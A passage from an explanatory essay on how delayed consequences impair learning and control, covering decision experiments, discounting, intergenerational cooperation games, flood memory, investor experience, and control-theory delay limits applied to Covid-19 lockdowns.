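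Patience helped a great deal. When organisations spent the first 60 per cent of the simulation trying known actions evenly and then exploited what they had learned, 84 to 97 per cent of them used the best strategy, depending on the delay. But with a delay of six periods, the simulation ran for 24,000 periods, which would take about 460 years at one decision a week.

These results are about a learning algorithm in an invented world. People have advantages over it because they can reason about causes, read a book or ask somebody. They also bring their own beliefs to the task, which can be a disadvantage.

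### Quick returns and confident managers

In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) tested people in two experiments with a simulated service firm. When delays were longer, both the general public and experienced managers moved towards strategies that produced quick gains, even when these were worse in the long run. Delay and uncertainty also made people keep the strategy they had believed in at the start. Managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, and they did worse than less experienced people when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected.

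A short conference paper, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, describes what appears to be an early version of the first experiment. Players set pay and decided how to organise work. They could take a "low road" of cheap, standardised labour or a "high road" of training, teamwork and better pay. The high road was 50 per cent more profitable, but its costs came before its returns. The experimenters recruited 859 people online and kept the third who passed a strict test of attention and understanding, of whom 249 completed the task. Each played four rounds of 24 simulated quarters and then chose a long-term strategy, with a reward for choosing well.

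Longer delays shifted the final choices towards the low road and significantly reduced the profits those choices would earn. Random variation in results also hurt, but only when delays were short. However, delay, random variation and the players' backgrounds together accounted for only 7 per cent of the differences in profit and 3 to 4 per cent of the differences in strategy, so other factors explained most of the gap between good and bad players. Inattention is unlikely to explain the effect that remained, because the screening had removed careless players.

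The experiments also differ from the simulations. Rahmandad's simulated organisations ended up with a wide variety of routines, but Rahmandad and Gary suggest that delay can make real firms more alike, because managers with similar training start with similar beliefs and learn too little to abandon them. If so, a company that compares its strategy with its competitors' may not discover its mistake, because they are making the same one.

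In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) found that people gave more weight to information about a reward when it came early than when it came late. Each choice gave people some information about their reward at once and some later, and the early information was no more useful. Impatience for money could not explain the bias, because the study paid every reward at the end. The bias also appeared when people were learning from someone else's choices. It grew as the experiment went on, so practice by itself made the error worse.

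Delayed consequences can also turn a choice into a habit. In *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, Perez and Urcelay (2025) had 290 people make pretend investments with immediate or delayed feedback. Delay weakened goal-directed action, which is behaviour that a person adjusts when its outcome changes in value. An overseer with this weakness might keep applying a remedy after it is no longer needed.

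### Evidence that people do improve

In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez tested whether people do badly at the beer game only because they are new to it. They had 20 people play it 20 times each. Every player was the distributor, and a computer played the other three positions by passing on the orders it received. Demand rose from four cases to eight, fell back to four and then to two, and returned to four. Fu and Gonzalez shifted the timing by up to two weeks in each game so that players could not memorise it.

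The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth. The average player's stock peaked at about 30 cases in the first game and below five in the last. Half the players thought aloud as they played. At first they talked mostly about their stock and the latest order, and hardly mentioned beer already on its way or what might happen next. By the last game they mentioned beer on its way about three times as often, and planning ahead, which had almost never come up at first, was one of the most common subjects.

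A second group of 20 saw only the information that mattered for their decision, with the other players' stocks and costs removed from the screen. Their first game cost $218, about 40 per cent less than the first group's, though by the twentieth game the two groups' costs were nearly equal. Some of the apparent inability to handle delay may therefore come from looking at the wrong numbers. These results are hard to reconcile with the view, which Fu and Gonzalez attribute to Sterman, that people lack the mental capacity to learn such tasks.

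But the players had help that managers rarely get. Their trading partners were predictable, and each new game returned the warehouse to its starting position, so mistakes did not carry over from one game to the next. Most importantly, the computer compressed time. Twenty games of 52 weeks would take 20 years in a real warehouse, and the products, suppliers and customers would all change in that time.

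Longer delays don't always make performance worse. Özgün and Barlas (2011), in *Analysis of the effects of different complexity factors*, asked 20 engineering students to set the price and radio advertising for a brand of lotion. Eight played versions in which their choices took between two and 11 weeks to affect sales. These students scored significantly worse than they had with no delay, but their scores improved as the delay grew longer. Eight players are too few to overturn Sterman and Diehl's inventory experiment, in which longer delays hurt performance. The lotion game also left out the feedback that made the inventory task hard, so a bad price did little lasting damage. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that any simple rule links the length of a delay to the loss of performance.

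Late feedback can even be useful. Rodriguez reports in *Wait for It* that curious people may remember the answer to a trivia question better if they have to wait for it. But a trivia answer clearly belongs to one question, however late it arrives, so this kind of learning doesn't require credit assignment.

Teaching can also reduce the stock and flow errors described earlier. Kumar and Dutt (2018), in *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, used a simulator in which students chose yearly emissions and absorptions and tried to bring atmospheric carbon dioxide to a target. The students then sketched on paper the emissions and absorptions that would stabilise the gas. Those who had played two rounds made fewer errors than those who had done an unrelated task. Students who had practised on the same problem presented as one about blood sugar or room temperature also improved, so they had probably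 learned something about accumulation in general. In another experiment, errors fell when students could test their ideas on the simulator while they sketched.

*Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (Choudhary, Rao and Dutt, 2023) compared 45 students who took a five-month course in system dynamics in India with 45 who did not. Those who took the course did better on the department store puzzle and similar problems, and were less likely to assume that a stock rises and falls with its flows. Some of the difference may come from who chose to take the course. Nearly all the participants in the Indian studies were science and engineering students, and Kumar and Dutt tested theirs immediately after practice. Neither study followed anyone into a job where delayed consequences mattered.

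### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth offered a way to reconcile these findings. He called a learning environment kind when feedback is prompt, accurate and plentiful, and wicked when it is missing, late or misleading. Experience improves judgement in a kind environment, but in a wicked one it may only increase confidence. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was admired for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues, going from bed to bed without washing his hands. He infected many of them with typhoid, and each case strengthened his faith in his method.

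The physician had plenty of practice and got his results within weeks but, like the factory manager, he had no way to see his own part in producing them.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with clear and fairly rapid feedback, to learn them. Firefighters and chess players generally meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics many years ahead do not, however long they have been doing it. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence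 in their intuitions is a poor guide to whether those intuitions are reliable.

Few large-scale decisions pass this test. Decisions about balancing an electricity grid probably do, because engineers see the effect of an adjustment within seconds and make many adjustments a day. Central banks' decisions on interest rates are an intermediate case. If a bank sets rates eight times a year and a change takes 18 months to have its main effect on prices, the bank will have made a dozen more decisions before it can judge the first. But it faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and can study other countries. Decisions about pension reform, nuclear waste sites and carbon emissions targets fail the test because their effects appear slowly and the decisions are rarely repeated.

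Quick results are not enough for people to learn from if they rarely face the decision. A government that closes its schools in a pandemic can see infections change within weeks, but its ministers may never face another pandemic. The same is true of the first release of a powerful new technology, which nobody has practised. Years in high office can therefore make people good at the parts of the job that give quick feedback, such as winning a vote or handling the press, without making them better at judging what a policy will do in 20 years.

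### Learning without living through it

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and people can learn by other means. No smoker could discover from personal experience that cigarettes cause lung cancer, because the disease takes decades to appear and a person has only one life to learn from. In 1950, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with similar patients who did not. Among 649 men with the disease, two were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Doll and Hill didn't have to wait 30 years for the answer, because they studied people who had started smoking that long ago.

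Comparing groups makes it easier to tell what caused a result, even when nobody can shorten the delay. A ministry that introduces a new reading scheme in every school at once will find that many other things could explain the results ten years later. If it starts with a hundred schools chosen by lottery, most of those things will affect the schools that had to wait equally, so a difference between the two groups is more likely to come from the scheme.

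The limit on learning from late consequences therefore depends on how often the problem recurs, whether anyone keeps records that allow a comparison, and whether people have a good enough model to know what to expect and when. It is not a fixed property of human minds. The last condition is hard to meet. In one set of Rahmandad's simulations, organisations that started with a correct map of how actions led to payoffs settled in about 340 periods, compared with about 1,800 for those that started with a random one. Organisations that started with a half-correct map took about 1,700 periods, almost as long as those with a random one.

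Records and models also lose value when the world they describe changes. Rahmandad let organisations learn for 2,000 periods, then altered the payoffs without erasing what they had learned. The organisations then performed worse than they had before the change. Restoring their early willingness to experiment made no difference, because their old beliefs soon determined what they tried. For an overseer in this position, noticing the change and experimenting again may not be enough. It would also have to work out which of its old lessons no longer hold, and the evidence for that also arrives late.

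## Do short lives and short memories make the problem worse?

Someone who knows what will happen in 60 years may still do nothing about it. Suppose a coastal town's sea wall will fail by then, and rebuilding it now would cost much less than the flood. A young councillor who expects to live to see the flood may give it less weight because it is so far off, which economists call discounting. A councillor of 75 may not discount the future, but the flood will happen to other people. And if the last flood was 80 years ago, nobody on the council may remember it or see why the town needs a wall.

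Impatience, losses that fall on other people, and forgetting all shorten planning horizons. They look alike from outside but need different remedies. A grant that repaid the town within five years might win over the young councillor. It would do little for a council that had forgotten about floods. That council would need a record of them and a reason to read it. Longer lives would also help more with some of these causes than with others.

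### How discounting works

Economists usually assume that people discount exponentially, by the same percentage every year:

*present value* = *loss* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the loss. At 3 per cent a year, a loss of 100 counts as 97 if it comes next year and as about 5 if it comes in a century.

This is not necessarily a mistake. If the town put 5.20 in an investment that earned 3 per cent a year, it would have 100 in a century to pay for the damage. But that justifies ignoring the flood only if someone sets the money aside, nobody spends it in the meantime, and money can replace what the flood destroys.

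Psychologists who ask people to choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones have often found that a hyperbolic formula fits the answers better:

*present value* = *loss* / (1 + *k* × *t*)

A larger *k* means more impatience. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, as these values for a loss of 100 show.

| Years until the loss | Exponential, *r* = 3% | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.03 | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.25 |
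|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 | 80 |
| 10 | 74 | 77 | 29 |
| 50 | 23 | 40 | 7 |
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 4 |

Hyperbolic discounters can also change their minds merely because time has passed. Suppose a repair costs 100 and prevents a loss of 120 a year later. A council with a *k* of 0.25 values that loss at 120/1.25, or 96, so it doesn't do the repair today. When it considers doing the same repair in ten years, it values the cost at about 29 and the loss at 32, so it plans to go ahead. Ten years later it is comparing 100 with 96 again, and puts the repair off. An exponential discounter would never do this, because an extra year's wait always reduces the value by the same proportion. Such a council may sincerely promise to act later and still fail to do so, so it would do better to commit the money in advance.

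### Rewards for later, and for somebody else

These formulas describe one decision-maker, but most large problems need a group to act. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) tested how delay affects cooperation by having groups of six play for real money. Each player started with €40 and could give some of it to a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the group gave at least €120 in total, each player earned a further €45. If it gave less, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing that bonus.

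When the bonus went to the players, they all gained by cooperating. If each gave €20, each finished with €65, but if nobody gave anything, each would have finished with €44.50 on average. *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), published by the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, reports how the results changed when the experimenters varied what happened to the bonus. When players would get the bonus the next day, seven of ten groups reached the target, and the average group gave €108. When they had to wait seven weeks, four of ten groups succeeded, and the average fell to €83. In the last version, the bonus paid for planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide for decades and provide timber for future generations. None of the eleven groups reached the target, and they gave €57 on average.

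At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a seven-week wait takes only about 18 cents off the value of €45. If the wait did reduce giving, the players were either much more impatient than that or expected their partners to be. But with ten groups in each version, a difference of three successes could easily be due to chance.

The oak trees made a larger difference, but they changed who benefited as well as when. The benefit went to a large number of strangers and not to the players, so even a perfectly patient selfish player would have given nothing. Yet players gave an average of €9.50 each. Jacquet (2013), in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, found this somewhat promising. One group reached €116, and all the players were anonymous, so nobody could earn a good reputation or feel ashamed in front of the others.

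People are sometimes more generous when the benefit goes to someone later. In *Taking the well-being of future generations seriously* (2013), people cooperated more in games where a future group received the proceeds of their contributions than in games where their own group shared them.

### When a few people can use up everything

A group can also fail to protect the future even when most of its members want to. In an experiment reported in *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014), five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. The pool refills for the next five people if the group takes 50 or fewer in total; otherwise it stays empty for everyone who follows. Each group has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Players gain nothing by leaving units in the pool, so the game measures concern for other people separately from patience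 about their own rewards.

About 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of ten units. But only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full when that group began. Two were full for the third group and none for the fourth.

Most players cooperated, but their groups still did badly because one selfish player who takes 20 units is enough to empty the pool, even if everyone else takes ten. When each player has a 68 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all five do is 0.68⁵, or about 15 per cent.

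Hauser and colleagues then had players vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and everyone had to take the median, or middle, amount, so three cooperators could outvote two selfish players. If the share of cooperators had stayed at 68 per cent, the voting rule would have raised the chance of saving the pool to about 81 per cent. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 per cent, which brings the chance to almost 99 per cent, and all 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some players care about the future but fear that others will exploit their restraint, and that a binding vote removes this fear.

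The vote reliably protected the pool only when it bound all five players. When it bound only three, the other two could still empty the pool. In simulations that reshuffled the players' real decisions, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound three.

In real fisheries and climates, nobody knows exactly how much people can safely take. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, set the safe limit at 40 units and told some players only that it lay between 30 and 50. Without a vote, groups refilled the pool 17 per cent of the time when they knew the limit and 23 per cent of the time when they knew only the range. With a vote, they refilled it 88 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively.

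The stakes in these experiments were very small: in the later one, a player who took a fair share of eight units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents. The players also voted directly on how much to take, while citizens mostly vote for representatives. Balmford and colleagues cite earlier research in which elected representatives made cooperation worse. The results are therefore better evidence about rules than about the generosity of actual voters. They show that a society can plan less far ahead than most of its members would if its rules let a few people decide for everyone.

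### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Future people cannot vote, so a majority that doesn't care about them can outvote the minority that does. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* summarises an experiment in which Kamijo and colleagues tried giving future people a spokesman. Groups of three students had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. For the first group in each chain, the selfish option was worth 3,600 yen and the sustainable one 2,700 yen, to be shared among the three. If the group chose the selfish option, both of the next group's options shrank by 900 yen. Later groups faced the same choice with whatever remained.

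In some chains, one member of each group had the job of negotiating for later groups, but was paid out of the present group's money like everyone else. These groups chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for groups without a spokesman. The other two members also moved towards the sustainable option, with 54 per cent of them favouring it by the end of the discussion, nearly twice the share among players in ordinary groups.

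The experiment had only 12 chains, and groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen, so its 60 decisions were not independent. Some students may also have taken the spokesman's role as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. But two larger experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, support the general idea. Testori (2026), in *When money is not enough*, found that people were more likely to choose sustainably when they knew their decisions would affect a future generation.

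People can also try to bind their successors. In *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, Halali and Perez (2025) let players commit later generations to continue cooperating. Many players supported this even though they had to give something up. Such a commitment would keep a selfish successor from undoing a good policy, but it would also protect a mistaken one.

### How long people remember a flood

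A society that cares about the future may still forget the dangers it faces. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked for signs of forgetting in where people built new villages. They chose seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, which runs through Prague. They then worked out how high 1,293 Czech towns and villages stood above the nearest watercourse, and compared those founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in the two 25-year periods after it.

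People built on higher ground for about 25 years after a flood. In the next generation they moved back down to about the same heights as before. Fanta and colleagues conclude that memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and that chronicles do not replace them. These floods came 61 to 224 years apart, so each one came long after people had gone back to building near the water.

The evidence for forgetting is weaker than this pattern suggests, because Fanta and colleagues had data on buildings but not on what people remembered. People need water every day and face a great flood perhaps once in several generations, so the founders of a village may have known about the danger and accepted it. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a growing population may have had little safe land left to settle.

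Other results are hard to reconcile with the simple account. People also moved uphill in the rest of the country, which was meant to serve as a comparison, and they moved further there than along the Vltava. Fanta and colleagues explain that many of the floods affected much of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves the study without an unaffected region for comparison. Among 252 places they checked in valleys with mapped flood zones, whether a place was founded before or after a flood did not by itself significantly predict whether it lay inside the zone. Villages founded after floods along the Vltava also stood higher in later centuries than in earlier ones, so people may have passed on some of what they had learned.

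### Crashes that people lived through

Financial markets offer a cleaner test, because anyone can look up past returns. If people learned as well from records as from experience, a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old with similar means would draw similar conclusions from the crash of 1929. Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2009) found that people don't learn equally well from the two. It compared how each American household invested with a weighted average of the stock and bond returns that household had lived through (NBER, *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, 2009).

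People who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks put less of their money into them. The later version of *Depression Babies*, which used surveys from 1960 to 2007, also found that these people were more pessimistic about future returns. Similarly, people who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. The analysis allowed for age, income and survey year, so these differences do not simply reflect older people's caution or the mood of the time.

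Recent returns had the strongest influence, but returns early in life still mattered decades later. This helps explain why few young households owned stocks in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, and why many did in the late 1990s, after a boom. Recent returns influenced older people less because they had also lived through earlier ones.

A lesson can therefore stop influencing a market even while textbooks still teach it, because the investors who learned it from experience die and new ones replace them. But experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Someone who avoided stocks for 40 years because of the Depression missed several long periods of growth. Whether longer memories of a disaster would help depends on whether the danger is still there.

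### Four-year terms

Office-holders usually leave their posts long before they die. Suppose a president considers paying for defences against a flood that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens during a four-year term is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent. The president will almost certainly have to defend the cost without being able to point to the benefit. Even if the flood comes, voters will see the damage it did but not the damage the defences prevented.

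American voters appear to give presidents little reason to plan far ahead. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared government spending on disasters with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage.

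Ordinary discounting can't account for this. If all $15 of damage would come in ten years, someone would have to discount at more than 31 per cent a year to prefer keeping the dollar. Voters may be that impatient, but it seems more likely that they didn't notice the preparedness spending or couldn't tell whether it had worked. Relief, by contrast, arrives when people are paying attention, and its recipients know who sent it. If that is the explanation, "myopic" is the wrong word for voters, because better information might change their votes without making them more patient.

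The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. It says they typically think the public prefers help after a disaster, and that they could win votes by funding preparation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the election results. People can sincerely support preparedness when somebody raises the subject but vote on other issues, and politicians deciding what to fund have to care about votes.

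### Would longer lives help?

If people lived for 200 years, many of those who approved a power station or a pension scheme would still be alive to deal with the results. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar situation in a shared-resource game. Players who had a 50 per cent chance of being the next generation themselves cooperated more than players who would never see the resource again.

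However, the higher chance of inheriting the resource did not increase cooperation when players also heard a recording of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suggest that the sound made players imagine a large group, in which they and their descendants would be less likely to benefit. This is only a hypothesis, but large groups do pose a real difficulty. People in a large country who lived longer would experience more of the effects of the country's carbon emissions, but each would still bear only a tiny share of the harm from their own emissions.

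Experiencing the harm is not always enough either. In a newer climate game by Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, described in the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*, groups of six suffered repeated damage during play, but this did not reliably make them cooperate more. Three of the ten groups in the 2013 game also missed the target even when success would have paid them the next day, and Moxnes's players overfished waters they alone owned.

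Longer lives might do more for memory. If a community's caution lasts as long as its witnesses do, doubling their lifespans could make the caution last twice as long. On the Vltava, people would then build on higher ground for about 50 years after a great flood instead of 25, which is still less than the shortest gap between the great floods. Witnesses would have to remain influential for more than two centuries to cover the longest gap.

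Discounting makes the benefit of extra years even smaller. If someone expects to live another 50 years and gives each future year 3 per cent less weight than the one before, an extra 40 years of life would lengthen that person's future by 80 per cent but increase its total weight in today's decisions by only about a fifth. The steeper hyperbolic curve in the table gives almost the same result. Longer lives could reduce discounting if people were impatient mainly because they might die before a reward arrived. But a healthy 40-year-old in a rich country has well under a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so removing that risk would hardly change a discount rate of 3 per cent.

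Many people already plan for much less time than they can expect to live. The players who may have given less because of a seven-week wait could expect to live far longer than that, and most of the voters who ignore preparedness will still be alive for the next two elections. For these people, living decades longer would extend the part of the future they already neglect.

Longer lives could also keep the same people in charge. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a remark usually credited to the physicist Max Planck, that new ideas win when their opponents die. It examined fields of life science in which an eminent researcher had died early. Afterwards, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, by 8.6 per cent on average in the working-paper version. The outsiders' additional papers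 were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many of their authors had not worked in the field before.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". The 8.6 per cent increase is modest and suggests that the stars discouraged outsiders but did not shut them out. The fields also lost the stars' own work and some of their collaborators' work. The study covers only scientists, and governments or companies might behave differently. It is also evidence about power more than age, because a star can dominate a field at 45 as thoroughly as at 75.

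If the harm comes from people holding power for too long, they could live longer without causing it, provided they gave up their posts after a fixed time. But fixed terms would bring back the president's difficulty with flood defences, because someone with 150 years to live and four years in office still has only about a 4 per cent chance of being in charge when the flood comes.

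## How fast must an overseer respond to keep control?

An epidemic can grow tenfold while officials wait for test results. For problems that keep doubling like this, control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, gives a limit on how late a correction can come. The limit applies to the overseer's response lag relative to the problem's doubling time.

### The delay limit

Let *x* be the deviation, or how far a system is from where the overseer wants it. Left alone, it grows at a rate *a*, so a deviation twice as large grows twice as fast. The overseer pushes back in proportion to the deviation, but each push reflects the deviation as it was a time *T* earlier. If *k* is the strength of the correction, then

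*rate of change of x* = *a* × *x*(now) − *k* × *x*(*T* ago)

With no delay, any *k* greater than *a* brings the deviation back to zero. To see what a delay does, take the gentlest correction that could work, with *k* only just above *a*. The equation is then very nearly

*rate of change of x* = *a* × [*x*(now) − *x*(*T* ago)]

The bracket contains whatever has changed since the overseer's information was current. If the deviation is drifting at a speed *v*, that change is *v* × *T*, and the equation gives a new speed of *a* × *T* × *v*. When *a* × *T* is less than 1, the new speed is lower than the old one and the drift dies away. When it is more than 1, the drift speeds up and the deviation runs away. The overseer can therefore keep control only if

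*a* × *T* < 1

A quantity that grows at rate *a* doubles in about 0.69/*a*, so the lag must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

Pushing harder does not get round the limit. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that no strength of correction works once the delay reaches 1/*a*, and that stronger corrections fail at shorter delays. An overseer with old information keeps pushing after the deviation has gone, and a hard push then sends the system a long way past the target. The longest delay that a correction of strength *k* can tolerate is arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²). For a deviation that doubles every ten days, this gives:

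| Strength of correction (*k*/*a*) | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 14.4 days |
| 1.1 | 13.5 days |
| 2 | 8.7 days |
| 5 | 4.0 days |
| 10 | 2.1 days |

The gentlest corrections tolerate the most delay, but they take a very long time to work. An overseer who wants to fix a problem reasonably soon has to respond well within the delay limit.

Many overseers act at intervals, such as a committee that meets once a month. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* shows that if the figures are *n* steps old, simple proportional correction fails once the deviation grows by a factor of 1 + 1/*n* or more per step. A monthly committee working from four-month-old figures therefore can't use this method to control a deviation that grows by 25 per cent or more between meetings.

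An overseer can tolerate a longer lag by also responding to how fast the deviation is changing. Suppose the overseer pushes against the old speed with a strength *b*. A drift of *v* now produces a new speed of *a* × *T* × *v* − *b* × *v*, which is lower than *v* as long as *a* × *T* is less than 1 + *b*. But *b* must stay below 1, because otherwise each response would be at least as large as the movement it responds to, and the swings would never die away. The limit therefore rises to *a* × *T* < 2, or about 2.9 doubling times, so responding to trends can at most double the lag an overseer can tolerate.

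### Balancing a stick

Balancing a broomstick upright on one hand poses the same problem. The further the stick leans, the faster it falls, and the delay is the person's reaction time. Short sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster.

*Dynamics of Simple Balancing Models with State Dependent Switching Control* (2011) describes a controller that balances a stick by responding to both its angle and its speed. With a short delay, many combinations of the two responses keep the stick up. This range narrows as the delay grows, and at a critical delay it shrinks to a single point.

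For a light stick with a weight at the top, the shortest length that anyone could balance this way is *gT*²/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *T* is the reaction time. A dropped object falls the same distance in that time. Someone who takes 0.2 seconds to react cannot balance such a stick if it is shorter than about 20 centimetres, and halving the reaction time would reduce the minimum to about 5 centimetres. Real people need longer sticks, because the calculation assumes perfect eyesight and a perfectly steady hand.

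Balance also depends on how well the person can see the stick. According to *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), balancing a long stick while looking at a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while looking at its tip. Weight makes little difference, so a heavy gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick. Trained people generally do better, which the paper attributes to a shorter delay between seeing and moving.

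Reaction time matters less when it is well below the limit. In *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (2018), people used a mouse to balance an on-screen stick that would fall in about two seconds if they did nothing. The simulated stick had no momentum, so it behaved like the deviation in the first equation, with 1/*a* equal to half a second. Most people can react to a visual cue in about half that time. *To react or not to react?* (2014), which used the same kind of stick, suggests that delay had little effect on how people controlled it. People don't correct every small lean, and the paper argues that chance partly determines when they decide to move.

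### Prediction in place of speed

An overseer can correct what it has already observed, which is reactive control, or what a model predicts will happen by the time the correction takes effect, which is predictive control. Someone shooting at a flying duck uses predictive control by aiming ahead of it. With a good enough forecast, an overseer can keep control even when its lag is far longer than 1.44 doubling times.

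Kunisch and Rodrigues use a forecast of this kind. It multiplies the current deviation by 2^(*T*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time, to allow for growth during the delay *T*. It then adds the effects of all corrections that have been issued but have not yet taken effect. These pending corrections correspond to the supply line that most beer game players neglected.

Suppose a canal has 100 tonnes too much weed, the excess doubles every ten days, and a clearance order takes 20 days to carry out. A manager who orders clearance in proportion to the current excess will lose control, because 20 days is longer than the 14.4-day limit. She can bring the weed under control if she instead orders enough clearance for the excess she predicts in 20 days, which is 400 tonnes minus whatever her earlier orders will have dealt with by then.

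The drawback is that errors in the manager's estimate grow as fast as the weed does. If her estimate of today's excess is wrong by five tonnes, her forecast will be wrong by 20. If clearance took 60 days, the same error would grow to 320 tonnes, more than three times the original problem. In general, an error in the starting point grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*). Shortening the lag by one doubling time therefore reduces the forecast error as much as measuring twice as accurately.

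A mistake about the growth rate also gets worse with time. If the weed really doubles every eight days, the canal will have about 566 tonnes after 20 days, not 400. No forecast can include surprises that happen after it is made, such as a farmer spilling fertiliser into the water. The extra weed will grow unopposed until someone notices it and a new order takes effect. Kunisch and Rodrigues also assume that the overseer knows the length of the delay, which Rahmandad's simulated manager got wrong.

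### An outbreak with a ten-day lag

If an outbreak doubles every three days and a government needs ten days to see the effect of a new measure, cases will grow by a factor of 2^(10/3), or about ten, before it sees that effect. These numbers are close to those for Covid-19 in early 2020. In *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) identified the short doubling time and the long delay before measures took effect as the main difficulties.

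In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, the control engineer Francesco Casella (2020) estimated both quantities by fitting a simple model to four national outbreaks. He found initial doubling times between 2.5 days in China and 3.4 days in Britain. A change in infections took nine to twelve days to show up in reported cases, because people were usually tested only after falling seriously ill and laboratories were slow to report. Deciding on a measure and putting it into effect took another two to four days.

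In Casella's model, active cases peaked at eight times their level at lockdown in Italy and ten times in France. The match with the tenfold figure is partly a coincidence. By lockdown, the doubling time had already lengthened to more than five days in both countries, so there was less growth during the lag. But patients took about a month to recover, so active cases kept accumulating after new infections began to fall.

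Governments deciding how long to wait can easily underestimate this multiplication. If 4 per cent of active cases need intensive care, as Casella estimated for Italy, a country with 5,000 intensive-care beds will fill them when it has 125,000 active cases. If cases will rise eightfold after a lockdown begins, the government has to impose it by the time there are about 15,600, when patients occupy only an eighth of the beds. Casella warns that politicians without mathematical training may not understand this until it is too late.

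With a doubling time of three days, the basic limit is a lag of 4.3 days, and responding to trends raises it to at most 8.7. A ten-day lag exceeds both, yet lockdowns brought outbreaks under control. The equation does not account for this because its growth rate is fixed and its correction removes part of the deviation, whereas a lockdown lowers the growth rate itself. If each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average, the outbreak shrinks without further adjustment, however late the reports are. Delay then makes the outbreak larger, but the government can still end it.

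In Casella's figures for Britain, the growth rate fell in two steps. On 16 March 2020, the government advised people to stay away from pubs and theatres, and the doubling time rose from 3.4 days to 5.8. A full lockdown followed ten days later, and new cases levelled off, again after about ten days. In India, the doubling time rose from four to six days before the lockdown to 12 to 14 days during its third phase, according to *Did the lockdown curb the spread of COVID-19 infection rate in India* (2020).

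The Indian paper credits the lockdown, but it measured how long the total number of cases took to double. That time gets longer whenever growth slows, even if the number of new cases each day stays the same, and growth can slow without a lockdown. Casella found that growth in China and France slowed before the lockdowns could have had any effect, possibly because frightened people had started to avoid each other.

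The delay limit matters much more for a government that wants to keep an outbreak at a manageable level without ending it. Casella calls this mitigation and says the British government pursued it until 16 March 2020. Such a government must keep adjusting its restrictions in response to reports, without knowing exactly how much each restriction achieves. Casella calculates that the total delay must be less than about a quarter of the doubling time to leave a reasonable margin for that uncertainty. For an outbreak that doubles every three days, the limit is 16 hours. With the delays of 2020, mitigation was feasible only if each infected person infected fewer than 1.1 others on average. Halving the delay would have raised that threshold to 1.2.

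These figures come from a linear controller, and Casella acknowledges that no theorem rules out a better policy. But *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) reaches a similar result for restrictions that act directly on the infection rate. Its simulated epidemic becomes unstable if the restrictions are delayed too long relative to the average time people are infectious.

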